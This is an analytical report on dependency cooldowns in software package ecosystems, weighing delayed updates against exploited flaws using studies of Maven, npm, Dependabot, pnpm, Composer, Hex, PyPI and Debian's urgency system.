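At least one group had a private exploit that worked on its chosen targets. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an operation that the security company Dream observed on 25 October, four days after the fix. The attacker, whom Dream suspects of links to China, combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of 25 machines running one vendor's firewall software. Three were on a network affiliated with the US government.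 Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacker's infrastructure, along with a hacking tool configured to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested AI assistance, but none of this evidence shows how much time AI saved.

The attacker had first identified about 19,000 firewalls with management pages open to the internet. About 5,000 of them revealed their software version, and the attacker narrowed these down to 240 by country and version. A firewall on the final list had about a one in ten chance of being broken into, compared with one in 200 across the 5,000, so the risk from the same flaw on the same day depended heavily on whether a particular attacker was interested in that firewall.

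On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the feared mass attacks had still not appeared a day later, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports none. Waiting a few days to install this fix therefore did little harm to most websites. But nobody could have known this on 21 October, when a reliable public exploit might have appeared at any hour.

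### Why an exploit may not lead to a break-in

Even a working exploit may fail against a particular application. The application might include the vulnerable package but never call the vulnerable function, or call it only with data that outsiders cannot influence. Visitors to a website may also be unable to reach a flaw in a tool used only to build the site. These cases reduce `p_v` in the formula because the release fixes nothing exploitable in that project.

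An update bot that compares version numbers cannot tell whether an application uses the vulnerable function. A developer can sometimes find out, but may get it wrong if the package calls the function indirectly. A fix can reasonably wait if the vulnerable code clearly never runs. When nobody has time to check, assuming that the code never runs is riskiest for internet-facing services.

Statistics about exploited flaws also don't show how many flaws attackers left alone. Madhavapeddy cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that the mean time to exploit is now minus seven days, which means that exploitation comes a week before the patch on average. It was around 63 days in 2018–19. The mean had already fallen below zero by 2024, before any of the models in the two large studies came out, so AI cannot explain the whole change.

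A negative average is not an argument for or against waiting, either. No update policy can prevent an attack that happens before the fix exists. But once the fix is available, attackers who already have a working exploit can use it throughout the cooldown without studying the fix first.

### E(d) for one, three and seven days

None of this evidence measures E(d) directly. The laboratory studies measure how often an agent can reproduce a flaw, and the field reports mostly record first attempts. We can still calculate how high E(d) would have to be before waiting did more harm than good.

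The table uses the invented losses from the earlier example, in which not waiting costs 0.01 per release. It combines them with the detection times that Santos-Grueiro recorded for 41 poisoned releases, so S is 0.12 after one day and about 0.02 after three or seven. Waiting d days and not waiting then cost the same when

`0.01·S(d) + 0.1·E(d) = 0.01`

which gives a break-even value for E(d) of `0.1 × (1 − S(d))`. The last column assumes that attackers break into 1% of the remaining vulnerable services every day, close to the rate that farnz suggested for random probing.

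| Wait | Break-even E(d) | Equivalent daily risk | Total loss at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0022 |
| Three days | 9.8% | 3.4% | 0.0032 |
| Seven days | 9.8% | 1.5% | 0.0070 |

At a risk of 1% a day, a wait of one, three or seven days is better than none, and one day is best. Going from one day to three reduces malware losses by 0.001 but adds about 0.002 in losses from exploited flaws. Going from three days to seven doesn't reduce malware losses further, because the longer wait would have caught no more of the attacks that Santos-Grueiro recorded. Slower attacks exist, so a seven-day wait has some value that the table leaves out.

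For a one-day wait, the evidence supports a low E for most fixes. Attackers may well try to exploit a prominent flaw within 24 hours, as they did with React2Shell, marimo and Langflow, but early attempts reach few services and many fail. A well-known service that runs the vulnerable code on the open internet is an exception, because its owners can't assume it will be among the last to be attacked.

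By the third day, the type of flaw matters more than the speed of AI. With PHP2Shell, E(3) was close to zero for an ordinary website because the public exploits did not work. With React2Shell, attacks were still growing rapidly, and E(3) for an exposed server could easily have passed the break-even point of 9.8%. This gap is much larger than any plausible difference between AI models.

Waiting a week is hardest to justify for flaws like React2Shell. The earlier comparison of update strategies against well-resourced attackers suggested that E rises steeply at first and then flattens. The growth in React2Shell attacks suggests that with mass exploitation, much of the risk instead arrives between the third day and the seventh. So a project might reasonably wait a week for most updates and still need the fix for a flaw like React2Shell on the first day.

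## What project histories show about fixes and cooldowns

An advisory-based exemption could help with React2Shell immediately because the maintainers disclosed the flaw along with the fix. Researchers who have reconstructed the dates of past fixes find that most fixes come out before the public record of the flaw. They also find that most projects take much longer than any usual cooldown to install a fix.

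### Releases that come before disclosure

The most detailed study covers Maven, the main package ecosystem for Java. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities from 257 code repositories into the projects that depended on them. The study dates a fix's release to the day the maintainers published the first version containing the whole fix, and a flaw's disclosure to the day its entry appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue. A project adopts the fix when its developers commit a change that moves it to the fixed release.

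The researchers had a full set of dates for 593 flaws, and the fixed release came before disclosure for 487 of them (82%). The share was almost the same whether the maintainers had fixed the flaw silently, with no public link between the code change and a vulnerability (81.6%), or had pointed openly to a report (82.8%).

For the other 106 flaws, the public record appeared before the fixed release, and users waited between a few days and more than four months for a version they could install. An exemption based on advisories suits these cases well because the warning already exists when the fix comes out.

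Vulnerabilities on npm also usually have a fix before they have a public record. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) examined about 1,500 vulnerabilities and found that this was true of 83.1%. The median gap between fix and record was 19 days.

### How fixes reach projects

Hasan and colleagues could date the adoption in 1,677 of the 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable version. Of these adoptions, 13.2% fell between the release and the disclosure, and 85.3% came after the disclosure. Half of those later adoptions came more than 88 days after the disclosure.

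Few developers seem to have updated in response to the vulnerability. The researchers read a sample of 171 pull requests and issues linked to adoptions of the fixed release, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. The rest were routine updates that happened to contain the fix. Projects adopted the fixed release a median of nine days after it came out if a bot opened the update, and 89 days if a developer did.

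The type of automation also mattered. The table groups all 1,677 adoptions by the traces of Dependabot that Hasan and colleagues found in each project at the time.

| Dependabot at the time of adoption | Adoptions | Median delay after the fixed release | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates only | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates configured | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

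Version updates can start earlier because they do not wait for an advisory. Projects had configured them for only 8.5% of adoptions, even though 78.2% of the repositories used Dependabot at some point.

Some of the difference probably comes from the teams rather than the bot, since developers who set up version updates are likely to maintain their projects more actively. A bot's proposal also has no effect until somebody merges it. In 30 cases, the pull request or issue had been open for a median of 74 days when the flaw became public, and the project took another 45 days to adopt the fix.

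The underlying records come from a dataset published in 2023, two years before Dependabot offered a cooldown, so the 10.4 days include no wait imposed by that setting. A three-day cooldown could add up to three days to that figure. It would slow the route that most often delivers a fix early, but would not affect projects without a bot.

The Maven records also give a rough idea of how many early adoptions a longer wait would affect. Projects made 95 of the 1,677 adoptions (about 6%) before disclosure and within a week of the release. Although this share is small, these projects were among the quickest to adopt fixes. A seven-day cooldown would have delayed all 95 adoptions, although an exemption could have shortened the delay where disclosure followed quickly.

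### A fix that looked like a routine update

A Next.js flaw disclosed in March 2025 shows how a cooldown can hold back a fix that has no advisory yet. Next.js lets developers write middleware, code that runs before a page loads and often checks whether the visitor has permission to see it. An attacker could skip that check by adding a particular header to a request. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) dates the first private report to 27 February. Vercel gave the report low priority because it seemed to concern only old versions.

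The release and advisory times below come from Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025). The date of the scanning template, a file that lets a common tool search the internet for vulnerable sites, comes from DIVD's *Next.js Middleware Authorization Bypass* (2025). The last two columns are hypothetical and assume a project on Next.js 15 whose bot exempts security updates from the cooldown.

| March 2025 (UTC) | Event | Three-day cooldown | Seven-day cooldown |
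|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March, 00:23 | Maintainers release the fix, 15.2.3 | Wait begins | Wait begins |
| 21 March, 00:23 | | Wait ends; bot can propose the fix | Still waiting |
| 21 March, 10:17 | Maintainers publish the advisory | | Exemption can take effect |
| 23 March | Scanning template becomes public | | Still waiting, if there were no exemption |
| 25 March, 00:23 | | | Wait would have ended |

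The three-day cooldown ends ten hours before the advisory appears, so the exemption saves no time. With a seven-day cooldown, the exemption cuts the wait roughly in half, but the project still waits more than three days for a fix that attackers can already study.

For the older versions, Next.js 13 and 12, by contrast, the maintainers released fixes after the advisory, on 22 and 23 March. A bot could have proposed these updates immediately if the advisory listed the new versions.

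### How long the advisory takes

Next.js was quicker than most. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from a fixed release to GitHub's review of the advisory. During a review, GitHub checks the advisory and matches it to the affected packages, and can then trigger Dependabot alerts. The figures cover advisories published after June 2022, when GitHub had finished automating its imports from the NVD.

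| Origin of the advisory | A quarter reviewed within | Half reviewed within | Three quarters reviewed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers, in their GitHub repository | 0.5 days | 2.0 days | 12.2 days |
| NVD | 7.1 days | 27.7 days | 127.2 days |
| All reviewed advisories | 1.3 days | 8.2 days | 54.3 days |

When the advisory came from the NVD, fewer than a quarter of fixes had a reviewed advisory before a seven-day cooldown would have ended. The table excludes the 4.3% of cases in which the review came before the release, so the true share of fixes reviewed in time is slightly higher than it suggests.

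These delays weaken the earlier argument for exemptions. In the model, the exemption let through 80% of urgent fixes. Suppose it lets through 25% instead, roughly the share of advisories that GitHub had reviewed within 1.3 days. Against the slower attackers, a three-day cooldown with an exemption then produces a loss of 0.0052, not much better than the 0.006 of a plain cooldown. Against the faster attackers, the loss is 0.024, more than twice the 0.01 of not waiting. The exemption would have to let through about 72% of urgent fixes to make the cooldown worthwhile against the faster attackers.

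The 25% figure is probably too pessimistic for urgent fixes. The model leaves out the day still saved when an advisory arrives on the second day, and maintainers may publish sooner when they know that a flaw is dangerous. Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams (2021), in *Open or Sneaky?*, found some sign of this in an older sample from seven package ecosystems. Among advisories that came out after the fix, the median delay was 20 days for high-severity flaws and 33 days for medium-severity ones, both far longer than a cooldown.

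Most of the time between a fix and GitHub's review passes before anyone publishes an advisory. Segal and colleagues found that once an advisory is public, GitHub reviews it in a median of less than a day, whether it comes from a maintainer or the NVD. They estimate that if 90% of advisories started with maintainers on GitHub, the average time from fix to review would fall from 129 days to 67. This assumes that maintainers who switched to publishing there would be as prompt as those who already do. The averages also include some very long delays.

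A bot could try to recognise a security fix from the release notes instead. Imtiaz and colleagues checked the notes for 499 releases that contained a security fix. The notes mentioned the fix in 61.5% of cases, but only 39.6% used the word "security" or "vulnerability", so a search for those words would have missed about three in five. Maintainers also tend to combine a fix with other work. The median release with a security fix changed 134 lines of code, while an earlier study that Imtiaz and colleagues cite put the median security fix at seven lines.

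### Why a few days can matter among months of delay

A three-day cooldown is about 0.1% of the time a typical npm flaw exists before it is publicly recorded. Robinson and colleagues found that the median time from the first vulnerable version to a public record was about 71 months, and the median time to a fix was about 59 months. These medians differ by a year, even though the typical gap between fix and record is 19 days, because each median can come from a different flaw.

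Adoption can be slow even when a flaw is widely known. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, was heavily publicised in December 2021. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki et al., 2025) measured how many days packages that used Log4j took to move to version 2.17.0, released on 17 December, or later. Of 2,210 such updates, 72.67% happened within three months and 95.07% within a year. These shares overstate how quickly packages adopted the fix, because the sample includes only those that eventually did.

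The delay depended heavily on the size of the version change. Packages that needed only a patch-level change, in the third version number, took a median of ten days, while those that had to move to a new major version took 109. A three-day cooldown could have added almost a third to the first group's median delay, but less than 3% to the second's.

Adding up days also treats every day as equally dangerous, which is wrong. For most of those 71 months, probably nobody knew about the flaw. Once the fix is public, attacks may start within hours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unnoticed flaw has a 0.001% chance of being exploited each day, and that the chance rises to 1% per day once the fix is out. The 59 months before the fix then add up to a risk of just under 2%, while a three-day cooldown adds about 3%.

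A project can control only the time after the release, and a three-day cooldown may be a large share of that time. The same cooldown can therefore be trivial for a team that updates twice a year but a significant delay for one that normally deploys fixes the next day. The first team would gain far more from turning on version updates, even with a cooldown, than from removing the cooldown.

Refusing updates altogether is no safer than delaying them. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated what npm projects would have installed in the past if their developers had pinned each direct dependency to one exact version instead of allowing a range. As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. Surprisingly, it also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with many dependencies, because of how npm chooses versions for the rest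 of the dependency tree.

### How projects have used Dependabot's cooldown

The studies so far mostly describe updating without deliberate waits. In the September 2026 study of Dependabot cooldowns, Tanaka and colleagues examined who had chosen to wait and for how long. From the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, they kept 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (9.2%) adopted the cooldown setting between its introduction in July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

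The researchers could identify a reason for 92 of the 135 adoptions, and security was at least part of the reason in 83. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 were in response to a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes.

Most maintainers used simple cooldown settings. A repository can set a separate cooldown for each package ecosystem it uses, and the researchers found 251 of these configurations still in place at the end of the period. Of the 244 that set a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Fewer than one in ten set a different delay for major, minor or patch releases. When maintainers changed the general delay, they always raised it, usually from three or four days to seven.

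The study did not measure how many attacks the cooldowns prevented or how many fixes they delayed, and some maintainers may have copied a suggested value, so the popularity of seven days does not show that it works best. The cooldown adoption rate the study reported also no longer reflects how many projects wait, because Dependabot now waits three days by default.

The study does suggest that the wait is a large part of these projects' total delay. The typical adopter merged Dependabot's pull requests within about 11 hours after they were created, compared with 19 hours for other repositories. A seven-day cooldown is about 15 times as long as the typical adopter's merge time. Because they merge quickly, adopters resemble the fast updaters in the Maven study, the group with the most to lose when a fix arrives without an advisory.

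In a few repositories, the cooldown setting caused a longer delay than intended. Some ecosystems did not yet support cooldowns, and an unsupported setting could stop Dependabot from running. Maintainers of the package manager Homebrew removed the cooldown from three repositories while they investigated why update proposals had stopped arriving, and later restored it. No repository in the study gave up cooldowns permanently.

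Maintainers can also exempt specific packages from the cooldown, which would let a silent fix through without an advisory. Only five of the 251 configurations exempted any. Some maintainers exempted packages from their own organisation, which they trusted more, and others exempted security-critical libraries, such as cryptographic ones, whose fixes they wanted quickly.

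## How deployed package tools let urgent fixes past a cooldown

Developers can get a package's fixes early by exempting it from the cooldown in advance, as a few Dependabot users did. Some tools can also lift the cooldown automatically once there is an advisory. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists three: Dependabot, Renovate and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir programming language. With most other tools, a developer has to hear about the fix and let it through by hand.

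The table compares the main tools as of late 2026. Composer, Bundler and Cargo are the package managers for PHP, Ruby and Rust, while uv and pip install Python packages.

| Tool | Minimum age | How an urgent fix gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Three days by default, for version updates only | Automatically on an advisory |
| Renovate | Adjustable | Automatically on an advisory |
| Hex | Off by default | Automatically on an advisory, unless an organisation's policy also sets a wait |
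| pnpm 11 | 24 hours by default | Named exclusion |
| Composer 2.11 | Off by default | Named exclusion or one-time override |
| Cargo, from Rust 1.100 | Off by default | Manual override |
| npm, Yarn, uv, pip, Bundler | Adjustable | Manual override |

Many of these settings are recent. npm added its setting in February 2026 (Socket, *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration*, 2026), and Composer added one at the end of October. Cargo's had not yet been released that month, when *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) described it as opt-in. Settings that are off by default may protect few projects, since fewer than one in ten popular repositories turned on Dependabot's cooldown when it was optional.

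The tools also measure time in different units. According to Cloudsmith's *How to configure time for cooldown policies*, a team using several JavaScript package managers has to express the same 48-hour wait in days, minutes, seconds and text. Cloudsmith has an interest in pointing this out because it sells a central alternative, but the different units do create a risk of mistakes. For example, pnpm counts in minutes, so a developer who enters 7, meaning seven days, gets a wait of seven minutes.

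The tools also differ in whether they cover indirect dependencies. pnpm, uv, Composer and Hex apply the wait while choosing versions for the whole dependency tree. Dependabot's cooldown only delays proposals to update direct dependencies. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) explains that creating such a proposal also regenerates the lockfile, which can bring in an indirect dependency published hours earlier. The axios and event-stream attackers both hid their malware in an indirect dependency, so a project that relies on Dependabot's cooldown alone is exposed to similar attacks.

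### Exclusions and overrides

In December 2025, a 24-hour cooldown in pnpm blocked a development team from installing an urgent fix. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes how the team got the fix by adding the package to pnpm's exclusion list.

Such an exclusion can stay in place after the emergency ends. In pnpm's example, a project that excludes webpack, a tool for bundling web applications, from the cooldown always installs its newest version from then on, regardless of age. If an attacker poisons webpack a year later, the cooldown won't protect that project. In the model, `a`, the share of poisoned releases that skip the wait, is then 100% for that package.

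Composer's exclusion list reduces this risk because an entry can name particular versions and record a reason. Composer also has a one-time override, `--no-cooldown`, which a developer can apply to a single package. It lifts only the cooldown, so Composer still blocks versions flagged as malicious. This block helps little in the first hours of an attack, before anyone has flagged the release.

A full `composer update` checks every package again and replaces any version still in its cooldown with an older one (Lyn Fatt, 2026, *Cooldown Dependency Policy now in Composer 2.11*). If a developer installs an urgent fix with `--no-cooldown` on Monday and a colleague runs a full update on Tuesday, Composer can put the vulnerable version back. Once an advisory exists, Composer's separate rule against vulnerable versions should make the update fail instead, but a fix without an advisory doesn't have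 this protection.

pnpm can have a similar problem when it falls back to an older release. Classmethod reported in July 2026 that when version 4.18.1 of the lodash package was too new, pnpm went back to 4.17.23 even though 4.18.0 was acceptable. If 4.18.0 had contained a security fix, the project would have missed it for no benefit.

Hex lifts its cooldown automatically when the version in a project's lockfile has an advisory. Hex's *Dependency security* explains that the exemption also covers that version's direct dependencies, because the fixed release may be impossible to install without newer versions of them. However, a malicious release of any of those dependencies could then skip the wait too. Dependabot limits what it lets in by proposing the lowest version that contains the fix.

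The automatic exemption in Hex applies only to a cooldown set by the project. If an organisation imposes a cooldown through a central policy, an administrator has to add an override for the urgent fix. That override needs Hex 2.6. Version 2.5 ignores it without a warning, so the fix stays blocked.

Composer's maintainers considered automatic exemptions but rejected them. According to *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026), they were concerned that someone who can publish a package could also file an advisory for it, or exploit one already open, to rush a malicious release through.

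### A fix on Monday and an advisory on Tuesday

Suppose a maintainer publishes a security fix on Monday morning and the advisory appears on Tuesday morning. The table shows what happens in three projects, each with a three-day cooldown. The first uses Dependabot, the second uses pnpm, and the third uses both.

| | Dependabot only | pnpm only | Dependabot and pnpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Dependabot holds the update | pnpm keeps the old version | Both hold the update |
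| Tuesday | Dependabot proposes the fix, and the team can deploy it | pnpm keeps the old version unless a developer adds an exclusion | Dependabot proposes the fix, but pnpm refuses to install it |
| Thursday | | pnpm accepts the fix when a developer next updates | pnpm accepts the proposed fix when the tests run again |

Dependabot saves the first project about two days, less the time GitHub takes to review the advisory.

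The second project does not update automatically even on Thursday, because its lockfile still pins the old version. If the developers do not update it until a week later, the cooldown accounts for only a small part of the delay.

The third project has two cooldowns, but only Dependabot's exempts advisories. pnpm rejects the fix because the release is one day old. The failed check may look like a problem with the fix itself, and a developer in a hurry may not realise that a pnpm exclusion would let it through.

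Classmethod documented the same refusal in a routine update. After a project moved to pnpm 11, its tests began failing on pull requests from Dependabot. In the example, the new lockfile included a release of caniuse-lite that was less than four and a half hours old. This database of browser features came in through another dependency, and its maintainers publish a new version almost every day.

pnpm checks the lockfile for a good reason. According to the release notes in flipdot's *chore(deps): update pnpm to v11*, version 11.1.3 began checking every entry before downloading anything, because a lockfile created on another machine could otherwise bring in a new release unnoticed. pnpm therefore closes the gap that Dependabot leaves for indirect dependencies, but it also blocks security updates that Dependabot has deliberately let through.

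Composer and Hex avoid the conflict by applying the cooldown only when they choose versions. Once the fix is in the lockfile, they install it regardless of age. However, they would also install a poisoned release that a tool without a cooldown had added to the lockfile.

Setting both waits to the same length would not have helped the third project, because Dependabot skips its own wait for a security update. pnpm's 24-hour default would cause less trouble here because the fix is already a day old when the advisory appears, but it would still block a fix released on the same day as its advisory. A team that wants both protections needs a quick way to add an exclusion for the exact version in the security update, and someone must know how to do this before an emergency.

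### A cooldown that never took effect

The May 2026 compromise of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, began with a cooldown that was configured but not enforced. Hsu's postmortem for Nx (2026) traces the attack to a contributor who was working on a different organisation's project on 11 May, the day of the TanStack attack. That project had set a seven-day minimum age, but it also required pnpm 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning because pnpm added support for it only in version 10.16.

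At 20:43 UTC the contributor ran an ordinary install, and pnpm selected a poisoned TanStack package that was 77 minutes old. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub token. Within a minute, the attacker used stolen credentials to push a malicious change to an Nx repository.

The attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console on 18 May. It was available for about 17 minutes on Microsoft's extension marketplace and 36 minutes on Open VSX, an alternative marketplace. Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx's analytics recorded roughly 6,000 activations. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's count may leave out updates to existing installations.

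Any working cooldown longer than 77 minutes would have stopped the original theft. But it would not have protected Nx Console users from the second stage, because the editor downloads extensions itself and can update them automatically. A project could make every npm package wait a week, and its developers' editors could still install the malicious extension within minutes.

Hsu recommends requiring at least pnpm 10.16 and failing the build on any older version. Newer releases also make this kind of mistake easier to notice. Nesbitt reports that npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise.

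Upgrading can cause a similar problem. The project in the Nx case kept its setting in `.npmrc`, and Classmethod notes that pnpm 11 no longer reads its own settings from that file. If the project upgraded, pnpm would apparently ignore a seven-day wait left there and apply its 24-hour default, six days less than the developers expected.

Dependabot's cooldown can also fail when a project groups its updates. Classmethod reports that if a group covers all packages and one of them has passed its cooldown, Dependabot includes the others in the same proposal even if they are still too new. This is likely to happen more often in larger groups.

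### Trustworthy timestamps

A cooldown is only as reliable as the publication time it uses. If the publisher supplies that time, an attacker can backdate a malicious release by a month and skip the wait.

This problem delayed Composer's cooldown. Packagist, the main registry for PHP, follows the maintainer's Git repository and creates a version when the maintainer adds a tag, instead of receiving an uploaded file for each release. The release time it records could come from the date of a Git commit or from a file in the package, and the publisher controls both. The slides for *Composer and Packagist Supply Chain Security in 2026* (2026) therefore listed attackers' control over timestamps as the obstacle to an otherwise easy feature.

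Composer 2.10 shipped without a cooldown. Packagist then began recording when it first made each version available, and Composer 2.11 uses that time for its cooldown instead of the publisher's date. If another registry doesn't supply a comparable time, Composer stops with an error that names the package. Developers can set Composer to accept the publisher's date from a registry they trust, but this brings back the weakness of relying on that date for every package from that registry. Some registries have already adapted. TheDropTimes' *Drupal.org Enables Composer Cooldowns for Over 16,600 Projects* (2026) reports on the change at Drupal, a website system written in PHP.

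A reliable timestamp also has to refer to the code the project will install. Attackers can defeat an age check by moving an old version tag to new code, as they did with Trivy. Packagist prevents this for its own packages by tying each stable version to one Git commit, so the published version does not change if a maintainer later moves the tag.

Other tools make different choices when they have no trustworthy release time. *Protect Against Supply-Chain Attacks with Release-Age Cooldown* describes the cooldown in Fromager, a tool that builds Python packages from source. Fromager rejects a release if the package index supplies no upload time, which is safe but could block an urgent fix. It does not apply the cooldown to packages fetched directly from Git, because whoever creates a commit sets its date, so those packages get no protection from waiting even though the project has a cooldown.

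Even a central service may use timestamps that don't all mean the same thing. According to Cloudsmith's *Policy as code*, the company's cooldown for Conda, a package system popular in scientific computing, relies on a field that may record either when the package was built or when the registry indexed it. If the field records the build time, an attacker could get past a one-week cooldown by building a malicious package and waiting a week to publish it.

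### New files in old releases

A Python release often contains several files, such as separate builds for Windows and Linux. Until July 2026, maintainers could add files to a PyPI release years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added malware to a version that projects had long trusted. A cooldown based on the release's age would not have blocked the new file.

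PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. Its maintainers knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, but they saw nothing to prevent one once attackers realised it was possible.

PyPI's staff had discussed limiting how long a release can accept new files since January 2024, but some projects relied on adding files to existing releases to support new versions of Python. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* reports a database query covering releases created since the start of 2025, which found that 1,295 projects had added a file at least 14 days after a release and 2,008 at least three days after. Another check of the 15,000 most popular packages found only 56 that had added support for Python 3.14 to a release after more than 14 days. Those projects can publish a new version instead.

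The 14-day limit leaves a gap for shorter cooldowns. A five-day-old release has passed a three-day cooldown but still accepts new files for another nine days. To close the gap, a tool has to check each file's upload time. A lockfile with checksums should also help because it does not list the new file, but a participant in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* pointed out that not all users have one.

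PyPI also warns users not to rely on the rule yet, since tools have no official way to check whether a release is closed to new files. Still, the rule improves security with almost no effect on urgent fixes, because maintainers normally publish a fix as a new version, which the rule does not delay.

### Delayed mirrors and package firewalls

A company can avoid many of these configuration problems by enforcing the wait on a server between its machines and the public registries. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a server that Bruno Jurković set up for his employer, with a seven-day wait for npm and PyPI packages. In its first 12 days, the server blocked 71 downloads, about six a day. The blocked releases he examined were ordinary updates to popular tools. The count is a useful measure of the inconvenience, but such a short trial can hardly show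 how much malware the server would stop.

A centrally enforced cooldown can work even when the package manager is old. Private Packagist, a commercial service for PHP teams, lets an administrator set one cooldown for every project, whichever Composer version it uses. A similar control for npm could have blocked the poisoned TanStack package in the Nx case if the contributor's computer had fetched its packages through the service enforcing it.

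GitHub (2026) introduced a package firewall for npm in October, which is in public preview for GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers. Administrators can set a cooldown and block packages with malware or vulnerability alerts. The firewall checks requests against these rules when a developer's tool asks for a list of versions or downloads a package.

The firewall protects only machines configured to send their requests through it, so a build server, coding agent or laptop that still contacts npm directly is not covered. Configuring each machine is easier to manage than a separate age setting in every project, but a company still has to find the machines it missed.

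Ruby's gem.coop has a simpler arrangement, a test server that delays new releases. Gooding (2026), in *gem.coop Tests Dependency Cooldowns as Package Ecosystems Move to Slow Down Attacks*, explains that the package manager does not need to support the delay. The server leaves delayed releases out of its list of versions, so the package manager can choose an older one as usual. Users can fetch urgent fixes from the main server, but the maintainers call this an escape hatch and do not recommend it for regular use.

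The two systems differ in who decides whether to let an urgent fix through. With gem.coop, the project can change the source immediately. GitHub's firewall lets a user request an exception for a package blocked by mistake. If an urgent fix has to go through the same process, how soon it can be installed depends on how quickly somebody approves the request. An administrator who responds within an hour adds little risk, but a request made on Friday evening could wait until Monday, when an ordinary three-day cooldown would be nearly over.

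An exception for a fix may also fail to cover the packages it depends on. Socket's *Cool-down policy (recently published packages)* notes that its service evaluates each indirect dependency separately, so if a fixed release requires another recently published package, an administrator has to exempt both. Exempting whole groups of packages would save time but also let through a malicious release of any package in the group.

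Central services can keep other protections in place when they lift a cooldown. StepSecurity, for example, still blocks versions it has identified as malicious even if an administrator has exempted the package, though it may not have identified a newly poisoned release yet.

None of these systems shows whether a new release is a real fix, so each company has to judge that for itself before approving an exception, often within hours and from the same public information. Nesbitt would prefer a shared, funded service that reviews urgent fixes, so thousands of projects don't each have to work out their own exceptions.

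## Who can declare a release urgent

Debian has run a shared system for urgent releases for well over a decade. A developer can mark an upload as urgent to shorten the time it spends in the unstable branch before moving to testing. A separate security team handles serious fixes for the stable release, which most Debian servers use.

### Debian's urgency field

Every Debian upload has an Urgency field, which *Control files and their fields* defines as how important it is to upgrade from earlier versions. The developer writes one of five values in the package's changelog and signs the upload, and nobody else has to agree. The developer can also add a comment, for instance that the upgrade matters more to users of one feature.

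A program called britney turns the value into a minimum wait. The table shows the settings in Lubuntu's *Template configuration file for britney*, a copy kept by a related distribution.

| Urgency | Minimum wait |
|---|---|
| Low | 10 days |
| Medium (the default) | 5 days |
| High | 2 days |
| Critical or emergency | None |

Adam (2017), in *developers-reference*, quoted the same figures for low, medium and high from Debian's live settings, and Debian Wiki's *Debian Testing* still gives a range of two to ten days. The two highest levels may have no effect. Levsen (2023), in *developers-reference*, argued against documenting them for that reason and because "people always think their issues are critical". He added that even choosing between low and high makes little practical difference.

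Automated tests may be part of the reason. The usual five-day wait drops to two days for packages with non-trivial tests (wRAR, 2025, *Question about tracker page for dante*). The tests have to pass on every processor architecture, according to Mathias (2025) in *Why excuses*. A well-tested package of medium urgency therefore waits no longer than one marked high. Debian also used to ignore any urgency above medium for packages that were not yet in the testing distribution, as Julien (2014) pointed out.

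Marking a release urgent shortens only the wait. Debian's *A short introduction to migrations* explains that britney also checks for new serious bugs and for packages that would become impossible to install, although the people who run it can overrule these checks. Gevers (2026) reports in *bits from the release team* that since May 2026 britney has also blocked new packages that independent builders can't reproduce, and that it accepts only files built on Debian's own machines. An attacker with a developer's stolen key could therefore cut the wait from five days to two but would still face the other checks. These mostly look for breakage, so carefully written malware might pass.

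Even with the urgency field, Debian's testing branch gets security fixes late. The wiki says testing has the slowest security updates of Debian's branches and advises its users to take fixes directly from unstable. Debian's *dtsa candidates*, a list of packages fixed in unstable but not in testing, has included five flaws in the logging library Log4j 2, all with urgency "not yet assigned".

### The security team's separate route

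Fixes for the stable release bypass this system. The security team must approve every package in the security archive, and according to Debian's security FAQ, the team appoints its own members. When they learn of a flaw, they check whether it affects the stable release, contact the package's maintainer, test a fix and build it for the supported architectures. They then publish an advisory on a mailing list that accepts only messages with a valid signature from a team member. In *Urgency for uploads*, Moritz (2022) told a developer who had read otherwise that the Urgency field is "completely irrelevant" for these fixes.

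The team changes as little code as possible. It usually adds the fix to the version that users already have, since a newer version might change how the software behaves. This also makes the fix easier to review. An npm project rarely has that option, so it usually has to accept whatever else the maintainer put into the fixed release.

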